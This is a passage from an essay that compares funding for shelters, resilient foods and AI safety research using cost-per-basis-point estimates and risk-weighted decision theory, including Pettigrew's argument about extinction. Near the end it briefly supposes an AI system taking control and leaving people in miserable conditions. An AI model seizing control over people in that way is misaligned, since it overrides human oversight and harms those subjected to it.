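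The estimate is just as sensitive in the other direction. Ord's 3% chance per century of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic implies a risk of about 0.6% over twenty years, which raises the estimate for the same bunker from 0.338 to about 76 basis points per billion dollars. Some of Ord's 3% is unrecoverable collapse, which a bunker might not prevent, but correcting for this would be a small change compared with the more than 200-fold increase.

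### What a basis point should cost

Funders need to know what else the money could buy before they can judge a figure such as 0.338. The forecaster Nuño Sempere reviewed this question in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. He notes that funders have to work with rough estimates and limits because nobody can run a randomised trial on existential risk, which would require several copies of the world.

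Sempere argues that people often confuse what a reduction in risk is worth with what a funder should pay for it. He estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that much because excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, removing a basis point of risk may be worth billions of dollars if one counts the lives at stake, but a funder with a limited budget should still refuse to pay billions if another project removes as much risk for a few million.

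He proposes a low price at which funders should be eager to buy and a high price above which they should refuse. The low price, about $5.4 million per basis point of risk removed, is what funders concerned with existential risk would pay if they spent everything they have, $3 billion to $15 billion, and removed all of the risk, which he puts at 7% to 30%. The high price, roughly $3 billion per basis point, is what humanity would pay if it employed 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe that was otherwise certain. At any higher price, even most of the world's effort couldn't solve the problem.

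He places technical AI safety research between the two. He assumes that the whole AI safety community, of 300 to 10,000 people, has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, then divides the community's cost by that reduction.

| Benchmark or project | Cost of one basis point | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's low price | $5.4 million | 185 |
| Technical AI safety research (middle estimate) | $27 million | 37 |
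| Sempere's high price | $3 billion | 0.3 |
| An earlier Open Philanthropy figure | $20 billion | 0.05 |
| Bunker, at the effective cost of $398 million | $3 billion | 0.34 |
| Bunker, at the average cost of $10 billion | $75 billion | 0.013 |

On these figures, AI safety research removes about a hundred times as much risk per dollar as the bunker, even at the lower cost figure for the bunker. However, Sempere and the superforecasters disagree widely about how dangerous the century is, and the comparison depends mostly on whose probabilities the donor believes. With Ord's pandemic estimate and the lower cost, the bunker would remove more risk per dollar than the research, at 76 to 37.

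The figure for AI safety research is also very uncertain. Sempere's estimate ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point and depends on how much risk the community has removed so far, which he had to guess. SoGive, the charity research group that commissioned the work, suspected that the community could be smaller than he assumed and could have removed more risk, which would make the research look more cost-effective. But it also suspected that each person could cost more.

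### Resilient foods against AI safety

The closest published comparison between protecting survivors and preventing an AI catastrophe is about resilient foods rather than shelters. These are foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. They would matter if smoke from a nuclear war, or dust from an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, blocked the sun for years.

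In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared the value of preparing resilient foods with that of AI safety research. They used a Monte Carlo model, which draws a value for each uncertain input from a range, calculates the result and repeats this many times, here 32,000. They ran the model with two sets of inputs for the food side. David Denkenberger chose one, partly from a survey of researchers, and Anders Sandberg chose the other.

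With the average inputs from the survey version, the food calculation for nuclear war looks like this. The chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia is about 0.6% a year, and preparations stay useful for 20 years. A war would destroy 42% of the value of humanity's long-term future, and preparation would prevent 30% of that loss:

0.006 × 20 × 0.42 × 0.30 = 1.5%

Food research costs about $80 million and, according to the model, would save 1.5% of the value of the entire future, or about 1,900 basis points per billion dollars.

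The AI side of the model works out what one more safety researcher achieves:

- An AI catastrophe has a chance of a little over 5%.
- About 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive.
- Doubling the total amount of safety work would avert 3% of the bad scenarios on average, so each of the 500 extra researchers would avert 3% / 500 = 0.006% of them.
- The first extra researcher achieves 1.4 times as much as the average one, because the most useful work gets done first.
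- Each recruit leads others to join, so that the field ends up with 2.3 more people instead of one.
- A researcher costs $6 million over a career.

Multiplying these gives a reduction of about 0.1 basis points for $6 million, or 17 basis points per billion dollars. By this rough arithmetic, resilient foods are over a hundred times more cost-effective. Denkenberger and colleagues report a lower ratio, 20, for the average dollar, probably because some runs of the model have a very small safety community, in which one more researcher achieves a great deal.

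Their main results are as follows.

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version: ratio to AI safety | Survey version: confidence that foods are better | Sandberg's version: ratio | Sandberg's version: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, in 2022 | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| The average dollar of about $100 million | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 3 to 4 | 93% |

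The advantage shrinks as spending grows because Denkenberger and colleagues assume that each dollar achieves less than the one before. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since people had spent under $1 million on resilient foods by then, while the model's AI safety dollar comes after $3 billion of other spending in that field.

"Confidence" here means the share of runs in which foods did better, so it covers only the uncertainty built into the model. Denkenberger and colleagues say that uncertainty about the model itself, and about whether anyone can predict the long-term future, significantly reduces their confidence. They also found that they had to set three inputs to pessimistic values in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's, before AI safety beat the next dollar spent on foods.

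In a separate comparison that counts only people alive today, they estimate that AI safety work saves a life for $16 to $12,000, and that preparing for a sudden 10% fall in world food production saves one for $0.20 to $400. Such a fall is much more likely than a full-scale nuclear war. A donor who distrusts guesses about the far future has more reason to look at these numbers, although they still rely on the same estimate of what AI safety research achieves.

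### Who supplied the numbers

Three of the four team members worked with ALLFED, a non-profit that researches resilient foods and could expect to receive some of the funding the paper recommends, so the team had a stake in the answer. Two of the four had also published on AI safety, which partly balances that interest.

ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four had ties to ALLFED. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results towards resilient foods. They add that the wording could too, because asking what percentage of the harm a programme would mitigate assumes it would mitigate some.

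Sandberg's inputs led to a similar conclusion, but this is less reassuring than it might seem because the two versions differ on almost everything that leads to it. In the survey, the average respondent thought that a 10% food shortfall would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term potential. Sandberg's figure was 0.03%, over 400 times smaller. For nuclear war, the figures were 42% and 7%. Sandberg also assumed that preparations would cost half as much and last nearly four times as long, which offset much of the difference.

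The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public, asked three people to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. They gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave the lowest rating in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"* (2023). Bates thought the paper could be extremely important to global priorities, but that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods because of it.

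Bates's main complaint was that the paper compared foods only with AI safety and never with doing nothing, so a mediocre food programme would look excellent next to a sufficiently bad AI programme. Bates also found it absurd that $86 million of research could prevent around 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The model seemed to assume that spreading the knowledge, supplying the raw materials and distributing the food would all go smoothly in a country that had just been bombed. The paper also gave benefits in the distant future the same weight as benefits today without testing any other weighting, which Bates said most economics editors would reject outright.

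Anca Hanea (2023), in *Evaluation 2*, was more favourable but asked whether the two dangers should be treated as independent. A nuclear war could destroy the factories that make AI chips, for example, and an AI system could affect whether a war starts.

In reply, Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They also agreed that future work should examine discounting, and that nuclear war and AI would affect each other in ways the model leaves out. They defended their probability of nuclear war as cautious, because the survey version counts only wars that start by mistake. They said they had chosen AI safety as a well-known yardstick, to attract new money to resilient foods rather than take it from AI safety.

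The cost concession is serious because, at the 100-millionth dollar, foods were only three to six times better than AI safety. If preparation costs several times as much as the paper assumed, that advantage could disappear, although the first few million dollars might still be very well spent.

The same team applied the method to disasters that cut off electricity and industry, such as an extreme solar storm, a cyberattack or a pandemic so severe that people stop going to work. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* covers measures such as a network of shortwave radios and plans for farming without machines. The first dollars spent on these measures were again more cost-effective than AI safety, with about 99% confidence. For the 30-millionth dollar, confidence fell to 88% with inputs partly from a poll at an effective altruism conference, and to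 50% with Sandberg's. Denkenberger and colleagues concluded that AI safety was the more important cause overall and should receive more money in total.

### Which inputs have changed

Both papers describe the world before AI's rapid progress in the mid-2020s. The 2022 paper cites GPT-3 as an example of how general AI systems have become, and puts spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. Neither the example nor the spending figure is a useful guide in 2026, when AI companies run their own alignment research on much more capable systems.

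The number of researchers has probably grown well beyond the model's estimate of 500. Sempere allows for as many as 10,000, including people whose work applies to AI safety but isn't labeled that way. If the true number is 5,000, each new researcher achieves a tenth as much in the model. But research has also become much cheaper. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested cost about $4 an hour, and the model doesn't account for them because it assumes $6 million per career. If the same amount of research now costs a tenth as much, the two changes cancel out.

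The comparison also depends on timing. Denkenberger and colleagues count a new AI safety researcher's whole career, and they assume food preparations stay useful for 20 years, or about 75 in Sandberg's version. They also say that human-level AI would cut short the value of the food preparations, either by destroying humanity or by bringing much better ways of coping. If such systems arrive within a few years, both investments have less time to pay off.

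Other inputs have hardly changed. Four more years without a nuclear war lower the probability of nuclear war in the survey version by only about a twentieth. The assumption that doubling AI safety work would avert 3% of bad scenarios is still not based on any measurement, yet it affects the result as directly as any other number. A donor in 2026 could reuse the model's structure but not its 84% figure.

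### How much to spend when the effect is uncertain

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks what share of its income a society should give up to reduce the risk, allowing for the possibility that the money achieves very little. He thereby examines the argument, made by some people, that it makes no sense to spend heavily on AI safety while nobody knows whether the spending works.

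In his model, the risk of extinction after spending x is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The starting risk is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove, so (1 − φ)δ₀ remains however much society spends. α measures how quickly spending reduces the removable risk. Jones's central case has a starting risk of 1% over the next ten years, half of which spending can remove. Spending a year's GDP (the total income of the economy) would remove half of the removable risk. He values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, the kind of figure that US agencies use for safety rules, and gives no value to future generations.

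In this case the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The share of the risk that could be removed ranged from none to all, and the effectiveness of spending ranged from zero to almost complete. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, mostly when the risk was low and spending barely worked.

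Jones is right that doubt about whether an intervention will work is not in itself a reason to spend nothing on it. A 50% chance of failure halves the expected benefit, but half of a very large benefit may still be worth paying for.

His percentages, however, look too high by his own valuation. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk in the central case would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP. The error seems to come from comparing a benefit measured in single years of GDP with a cost measured in ten-year periods. When both are measured in years, even the first and most effective dollar returns only about 42 cents, so the best level of spending in the central case is zero.

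Large spending could still be justified, because the result changes quickly with the size of the danger. If the starting risk is 5%, which is close to the median estimate among AI researchers, rather than 1%, the first dollar returns about $2. Even at a 1% risk, it returns more than a dollar if future generations count for twice as much as people alive today, which Jones treats as a modest degree of concern for them. The case for spending therefore depends on an estimate of the danger as well as the high value of life.

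### Why the highest estimates tend to be too high

Mistakes like the one in Jones's percentages are common, even in careful work. In their reply to the evaluators, Denkenberger and colleagues converted a benefit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the future's value per dollar into 500 basis points per billion dollars, when the correct figure is 2,000. Sempere's review mentions a Rethink Priorities example in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces risk by 0.6%, and gives the cost as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. The correct cost is $133 million to $333 million, about 80 times more.

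Random errors don't cancel out when a donor picks the project with the highest estimate, because that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose ten projects are all really worth 1, and an analyst estimates each one with a typical error of 3 in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 5.6 on average, so a donor who funds that project will be disappointed, even though none of the estimates was biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision analysis, named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is worse for projects that are hard to evaluate. With a typical error of 0.5, the highest estimate would average only about 1.8.

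Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should therefore not take such estimates literally. They should begin with a prior, meaning what they would expect of a project of this kind before seeing the calculation, and then move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. If both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is:

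adjusted value = prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean)

k = (prior spread)² / ((prior spread)² + (error)²)

Both the spread and the error are standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from the average. As the error grows, k falls from close to 1 to close to 0, and the donor goes from accepting most of the estimate to staying near the prior.

Suppose a donor expects projects to be worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst estimates that a shelter is worth 2, with an error of 0.5, and that an alignment project is worth 5, with an error of 3.

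- Shelter: k = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the adjusted value is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8.
- Alignment project: k = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so the adjusted value is 1 + 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 1.4.

The shelter now has the higher expected value, even though its original estimate was less than half the alignment project's. The alignment project would have needed an estimate of 9 to match it. The donor is still choosing whatever has the higher expected value and has not become averse to risk. So someone who says "I prefer the project with better evidence" may be applying the expected value rule correctly.

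This doesn't apply to the running example, where the probabilities are given in the description, so there is no error to correct. In practice, the adjustment can also count the same doubt twice if the analyst was already sceptical and chose cautious inputs for that reason.

The more important disagreement is about the prior. A standard deviation of 1 means the donor thinks a project worth 5 is almost impossible. Someone who believes that a few projects achieve far more than the rest would use a wider prior for alignment research. With a standard deviation of 3, k rises to 0.5 and the alignment project's adjusted value rises to 3, well above the shelter's. Supporters of alignment research can reasonably say that this prior is right if AI is as dangerous as they believe, but they need evidence for it other than the high estimates themselves.

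Supporters of shelters also can't assume that the error of 0.5 applies to their project. An error that small might suit a project whose benefits people have often measured, such as a medical treatment, but the bunker's score changed by a factor of more than 200 depending on whose estimate of the pandemic risk was used. If the shelter's error is also 3, its estimate of 2 shrinks to 1.1, below the alignment project's 1.4.

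## Risk aversion about how the world turns out

A donor might accept every estimate in a comparison and still object to ranking the projects by expected value. Under that rule, an improvement of a given size counts the same whether the world is terrible or good. Someone with outcome risk aversion gives extra weight to the worse ways the whole world could turn out. In the running example, such a person would usually prefer either of the uncertain projects to the sure gain, even though the sure gain may seem the obvious choice for them.

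### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of options that cause trouble for expected utility. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give a version with simple probabilities. Suppose a patient must choose between two treatments:

- A: 4 extra years of life for certain;
- B: a 98% chance of 4 years, a 1% chance of 40 years and a 1% chance of nothing.

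Another patient has a worse illness and a different pair of treatments:

- C: a 1% chance of 40 years, otherwise nothing;
- D: a 2% chance of 4 years, otherwise nothing.

Many people would choose A, because it rules out getting nothing. They would also choose C, because both treatments will probably fail and C offers far more if it works.

No way of valuing the years makes both choices maximise expected utility. Let getting nothing be worth 0, 4 years be worth s and 40 years be worth l. Choosing A means s is greater than 0.98s + 0.01l, so s must be more than half of l. Choosing C means 0.01l is greater than 0.02s, so s must be less than half of l.

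The two choices together violate Independence, the condition that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what they have in common. A and B both give 4 years in 98% of cases, and C and D both give nothing in 98% of cases. Setting those cases aside, both pairs offer the same choice between a 2% chance of 4 years and a 1% chance of 40.

A defender of expected utility can say that people who choose A and C are making a mistake. Alternatively, they can argue that getting nothing from B is worse than getting nothing from C, because the patient will regret having given up a sure thing. If so, the outcomes differ and the choices are consistent. This second defence is plausible for a patient, but less so for a donor, whose regret matters very little compared with the lives at stake.

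### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that people who choose A and C can be perfectly rational. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, builds on earlier work by the economist John Quiggin. It works like this:

1. List the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Start with the value of the worst one, which the option is certain to reach.
3. For each step up to a better outcome, find the probability of doing at least that well.
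4. Put that probability through a function r, which expresses the chooser's attitude to risk, and multiply the result by the size of the step.
5. Add everything up.

For outcomes v₁ to vₙ, in order from worst to best:

REU = v₁ + r(P₂)(v₂ − v₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

Here P₂ is the probability of getting at least v₂, and so on. The function r never falls as the probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of reaching some level counts as 25% and a 10% chance counts as 1%, so improvements that happen only when things go well count for less.

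With r(p) = p² and each year worth 1, treatment A scores 4 and B scores 3.92, while C scores 0.004 and D scores 0.0016. The rule therefore allows choosing A over B and C over D, a combination that expected utility forbids.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew illustrates how this attitude differs from losing interest in a good as one gets more of it. His example is a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally, however many she has seen. At one nature reserve she will certainly see 49 new species, and at another she will see either 100 or none, with equal chances. Under expected utility theory she should take the gamble, since it is worth 50, but Pettigrew thinks she could reasonably choose the 49. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth only 25 to her, so this function represents quite strong risk aversion.

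Critics object that the rule can make people give up a sure benefit. Suppose the birdwatcher faces that choice, and then a second one in which the gamble lets her see 100 species exactly when the first gamble would let her see none. She sees 98 species if she plays safe both times, but is certain to see 100 if she gambles both times. Pettigrew replies that she would gamble both times if she knew that both choices were coming. If she did not know, the loss does not prove her irrational, because people who maximise expected utility can also make a losing pair of bets when new evidence arrives between them. The reply seems fair, but it requires people to consider their choices together, which a donor who makes grants for decades can only partly do.

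### The running example with risk aversion

In the running example, the world is worth 100 with 88% probability and 0 otherwise. All three projects raise its expected value by 1, but their scores differ when r(p) = p².

| Option | Calculation | Risk-weighted expected utility | Gain over no donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No donation | 0.88² × 100 | 77.44 | |
| Sure gain | 1 + 0.88² × 100 | 78.44 | 1.00 |
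| Shelter | 0.90² × 50 + 0.88² × 50 | 79.22 | 1.78 |
| Alignment programme | 0.89² × 100 | 79.21 | 1.77 |

The expression for the shelter's value has two terms because the shelter gives a 90% chance of a world worth at least 50 and an 88% chance of one worth 100.

The shelter and the programme both do better than the sure gain because they benefit only worlds that would otherwise be worth nothing, while the sure gain mostly benefits worlds where no catastrophe happens. With no donation, a catastrophe has a probability of 12%, but the rule gives it a weight of 1 − 0.88², or about 23%. The alignment programme's chance of success could fall from 10% to about 5.7% before the risk-averse donor would prefer the sure gain.

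The shelter beats the programme by only 0.01. A risk-averse donor slightly prefers it because it improves twice as many of the worst cases, each by half as much. But the programme would beat the shelter if its chance of success were 10.1% instead of 10%, so risk aversion gives almost no help in choosing between the two.

Extreme risk aversion favours the sure gain, because it is the only option that adds something even when an AI catastrophe happens and no project prevents it. With r(p) = p³¹, the sure gain beats both other options. But someone with that attitude would also prefer 4 for certain to a 90% chance of 100, which few people would think reasonable.

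### Insurance and lottery tickets

More generally, Buchak compares three kinds of programme. A steady increase programme makes ordinary life a little better, as mosquito nets and cash transfers do. Existential insurance, such as campaigns against nuclear weapons or for pandemic precautions, makes a terrible event less likely or less harmful. An existential lottery ticket makes a wonderful event more likely, such as the settlement of Mars or a great extension of human life.

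She gives the terrible event a value of −100, the ordinary outcome 0 and the wonderful event 100. The table uses assumed probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%, respectively, and again r(p) = p².

| Programme | What it changes | Gain in expected value | Gain in risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | Terrible event falls from 5% to 4% | 1 | 1.91 |
| Steady increase | Ordinary outcome improves by about 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
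| Existential lottery ticket | Wonderful event rises from 5% to 6% | 1 | 0.11 |

In Buchak's comparison, a risk-averse donor prefers insurance, then the steady increase, then the lottery ticket, while a donor who likes risk ranks them in the opposite order. Neither ranks the steady increase first, so caring about this kind of risk gives no reason to choose the option that is certain to help. A donor who chooses it must have another reason, such as a dislike of unknown probabilities or a desire to be sure that their own donation helps.

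In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), an earlier version of his paper, Pettigrew reports that Buchak used this approach in a 2019 lecture. She argued that a fixed sum is better spent on averting extinction than on improving people's health today, but better spent on health today than on making a wonderful distant future more likely.

All this assumes that the programmes have the same expected value and that the terrible event is far worse than the present state of the world. Some people would reject the second assumption, because the present world already includes much poverty and early death, and because the assumption depends on adding up gains and losses across many people.

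Buchak's scheme classes both shelters and alignment research as existential insurance. Alignment research can also resemble a lottery ticket, because some supporters hope that well-behaved AI systems would cure diseases and make everyone rich. Suppose an alignment programme did nothing to prevent the AI catastrophe but had a 1% chance of turning a world worth 100 into one worth 200. Its expected value would still be 89, but its risk-weighted score would be only 77.45, barely better than no donation. If half of its expected benefit came from preventing the catastrophe and half from the better world, it would score 78.33, just below the sure gain. The prospect of avoiding disaster is therefore a much stronger reason for a risk-averse donor to fund alignment research than the prospect of a utopia.

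### Reducing the loss or reducing its probability

Economists have studied a similar choice in the theory of insurance. *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments* credits Ehrlich and Becker (1972) with distinguishing self-insurance, which reduces the severity of a loss, from self-protection, which reduces its probability. Resilience measures such as shelters are self-insurance, and prevention measures such as alignment research are self-protection.

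Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* that more risk-averse people spend more on reducing the severity of a loss. They don't always spend more on reducing its probability, because prevention costs money even when it fails.

Suppose a household has £100,000 and a 10% chance of a fire that would destroy £50,000 of it. It can spend £2,000 on either sprinklers that would limit the damage to £30,000 or new wiring that would cut the chance of a fire to 6%. Either purchase leaves its average wealth at £95,000, the same as buying nothing. But if a fire breaks out, the household has £68,000 left with the sprinklers, £50,000 with neither and £48,000 with the wiring. A household that looked only at the worst case would buy the sprinklers and refuse the wiring.

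A less extreme household might still buy the wiring. With r(p) = p², buying nothing scores 90,500, the wiring 92,180 and the sprinklers 92,300. Hofmann states more generally, in *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving*, that more risk-averse people spend more on prevention only if the probability of the loss is small enough. If the chance of a fire were 70% and the wiring reduced it to 66%, the same household would score 53,780 with the wiring and 54,500 without it.

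*Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks* (Courbage, 2017) cites research on preventive measures that may fail, which adds a second risk to the original one. Alignment research can fail in the same way. If it does, the AI catastrophe still happens, and the money could have paid for the sure gain instead.

This gives the shelter only limited support, because a shelter leaves the AI catastrophe just as bad as before. For the world as a whole, it only reduces the chance of ending up with nothing from 12% to 10%, which is why its score is so close to the programme's. It would raise the worst case only if a pandemic were the worst thing that could happen.

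Hofmann's condition also matters for people who think an AI catastrophe is very likely. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is only 10%, and a project would raise it to 11%. The project still adds 1 to expected value, but with r(p) = p² it adds just 0.21 to the risk-weighted score, less than the sure gain does. When disaster is the expected outcome, survival is the unlikely gain that risk aversion discounts. With this function, risk aversion stops favoring the project when the chance of a good outcome falls below about half. Pessimists may still have good reason to fund alignment research, because a successful project removes more danger when there is more of it, but their reason would have to be its higher expected value.

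### Pettigrew's argument about a miserable future

So far, extinction has been the worst outcome. Pettigrew considers what happens if humanity might survive for a very long time in misery, perhaps because a small group in power has enslaved everyone else. His argument has four premises:

1. The morally right choice is whatever the correct theory of decision recommends, given how good each outcome really is.
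2. The correct theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. Donors should use their own attitudes to risk, provided these are reasonable.
4. On current evidence, a moderately risk-averse donor gets a higher score by making extinction more likely than by making it less likely or doing nothing.

It follows that a moderately risk-averse donor should support human extinction. Pettigrew doesn't ask anyone to act on this. He expects many readers to conclude that something must be wrong with the moral theory he started from, but he takes no position himself.

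The fourth premise rests on a model with four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life, and the long futures last a billion years.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

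One imaginary charity lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and another raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion, so the first charity makes both the happy and the miserable future slightly more likely. Because the happy future is a hundred times more probable than the miserable one, the first charity adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

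With r(p) = p^1.5, which is milder than p², the ranking reverses. The long happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future now counts five times as much as the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely.

Pettigrew tried other probabilities of extinction, and larger and smaller effects for the charities, and the result held. But it depends heavily on the long happy future having a probability of only 1 in 100,000. If that figure is 1 in 1,000, and the miserable future stays a hundred times less likely, the charity that prevents extinction ranks far higher with r(p) = p^1.5. Even with r(p) = p², it ranks higher once the happy future has a probability above about 1%. Many people who work on existential risk think a long happy future is much more likely than that if humanity survives this century, so they can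 accept Buchak's rule and still reject Pettigrew's conclusion.

The result also depends on what makes a future good. Pettigrew counts only human pleasure and pain, but a happy future might also contain art and science that are valuable in themselves. If art and science made the happy future more than 2.5 times as good, a donor with r(p) = p^1.5 would prefer to prevent extinction. A slightly more risk-averse donor, with an exponent of 1.6, would still prefer extinction even if they made that future eight times as good.

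### Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew's second version of the argument is meant to apply even to donors who don't mind risk. It replaces the third premise with the claim that donors should combine the risk attitudes of everyone their choice could affect, giving extra weight to the most risk-averse. He imagines eight climbers on one rope. Their leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to go on and risk serious injury to them all. If five of the eight would go on and three would turn back, Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Many future people will probably dislike risk, so he argues that donors should choose cautiously for them too.

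Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, replying in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, think there is a simpler explanation. The leader should turn back because she has no right to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has consented, without first finding out how the patient feels about risk in general.

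Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that people's preferences about risk show what is good for them. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the preferences that Allais described. One policy gives Ann treatment A and Bob treatment C, and another gives Ann treatment B and Bob treatment D. Both prefer the first policy. But the random draws could be arranged so that the two policies always produce the same pair of results, with Ann and Bob sometimes changing places. An impartial official would then have no reason to share their preference for the first policy, or to prefer the second. They conclude that Ann and Bob's preferences about risk are probably not a guide to their interests.

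A further difficulty is that a choice can affect who will exist and what they will think about risk. Suppose a woman can have a child now, whose life may be very happy or very unhappy, or a different child later, whose life will certainly be fairly good. The first child would grow up to dislike risk and the second to enjoy it. If she has the first, that child's attitude implies that she should have waited. If she waits, the second child's attitude implies that she should have taken the chance. Either choice turns out to be wrong under the principle, so it can't guide her.

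Pettigrew can reply that a cautious choice is still right if every population that might exist would be risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this is unlikely, and the same puzzles return if the populations differ in how risk-averse they are. Their objection seems strong against the second version of the argument, but it doesn't affect a donor who is personally risk-averse and accepts the original third premise.

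### Whether causing extinction would reduce the danger

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that such a donor has better ways to avoid a miserable future, such as working against permanent dictatorship or factory farming. Whatever one thinks about risk, it is better to replace a given chance of misery with an equal chance of a good future than with an equal chance of extinction.

Trying to cause extinction could also make misery more likely. Even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement accepts that people will not all stop having children, so the realistic methods would be ones such as war, engineered diseases and extreme climate change. A failed attempt would leave survivors in a much worse world. This is a persuasive practical reason not to act on Pettigrew's conclusion, but it doesn't show that a risk-averse donor should pay to make humanity's future longer, since the donor could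 also do nothing.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a further problem for the second premise, Buchak's rule itself. Suppose that civilisations on Earth and on a nearby planet will either all become utopias, with a probability of 70%, or all become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², this gamble scores −2 for each planet, so a donor who follows the rule would rather both were empty. Humanity could die out now, or die out later after waiting for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet too. The rule favours dying out now, which scores −2, over waiting, which scores −15.5, even though waiting seems better because it might allow humanity to stop a gamble that the donor thinks nobody should take.

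Waiting does so badly because it cuts the chance of a utopia on the other planet from 70% to 35%, which reduces the weight the rule gives that best outcome by three quarters. The weight of a dystopia falls by less than half. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is a good enough reason to abandon the rule, but it suggests that avoiding risk, as Buchak's rule measures it, is not the same as trying to prevent suffering.

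### Saving the future and improving it

A shelter helps humanity survive but does little to determine what kind of life follows. The survivors might build a decent society, or they might be ruled for generations by whoever controlled the food. Pettigrew's argument therefore applies quite directly to shelters.

In the running example, however, this possibility barely changes how a risk-averse donor rates the shelter. Suppose the world it saves might be worth −50 instead of 50. The shelter is then better than doing nothing if the chance of the bad result is below 50% by expected value, or below about 47% with r(p) = p². Pettigrew's effect nearly disappears because the example gives a good future an 88% probability, so saving the world from a catastrophe still improves one of the worst cases.

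Alignment research may do more than help people survive, since an AI system that took control might leave them alive in terrible conditions. Suppose a tenth of the AI catastrophes in the running example lead to a world worth −100 instead of 0. With r(p) = p², the alignment programme now adds 1.97 to the score, while the shelter still adds 1.78. Part of this advantage comes from the programme's higher expected value, now 1.1 above no donation, and the rest from the extra weight on the worst outcome.

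Pettigrew tested a case in which both of his charities also made good futures more likely than miserable ones. With r(p) = p^1.5, a small improvement was enough for the charity that prevents extinction to rank above the other. With r(p) = p², even an eighteenfold improvement in the odds of a happy future over a miserable one was not enough. This result again assumes that a long happy future is extremely unlikely to begin with.

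Alignment research could also make the future worse. Pettigrew warns that safety researchers who work out how someone might misuse a technology could give that person a plan. A more basic worry is that an aligned system would be very useful to a small group that wanted permanent power. Permanent rule by such a group is close to the miserable future Pettigrew describes. A risk-averse donor therefore has reason to ask who would control the systems a project helps align, as well as how likely the project is to succeed.

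## Wanting one's own money to make a difference

A donor who picks the sure gain in the running example may dislike the thought of their money achieving nothing. This attitude is called difference-making risk aversion, which means giving extra weight to the possibility that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm. The donor is probably not worried about the worst ways the world could turn out, because that worry would be a reason to choose one of the other two projects.

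To measure it with Buchak's rule, the donor applies the function r to their own effect, which is the value of the world with the gift minus its value without it. With r(p) = p², as before, the three projects score as follows.

| Option | Donor's effect | Expected value | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Shelter | 50 with a 2% chance | 1 | 0.02 |
| Alignment programme | 100 with a 1% chance | 1 | 0.01 |

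When the donor applied the same function to the whole world, the sure gain ranked last, because help in a catastrophe improves one of the worst cases. When the donor considers only their own effect, the shelter saving half the world is a rare best case, so the rule discounts it.

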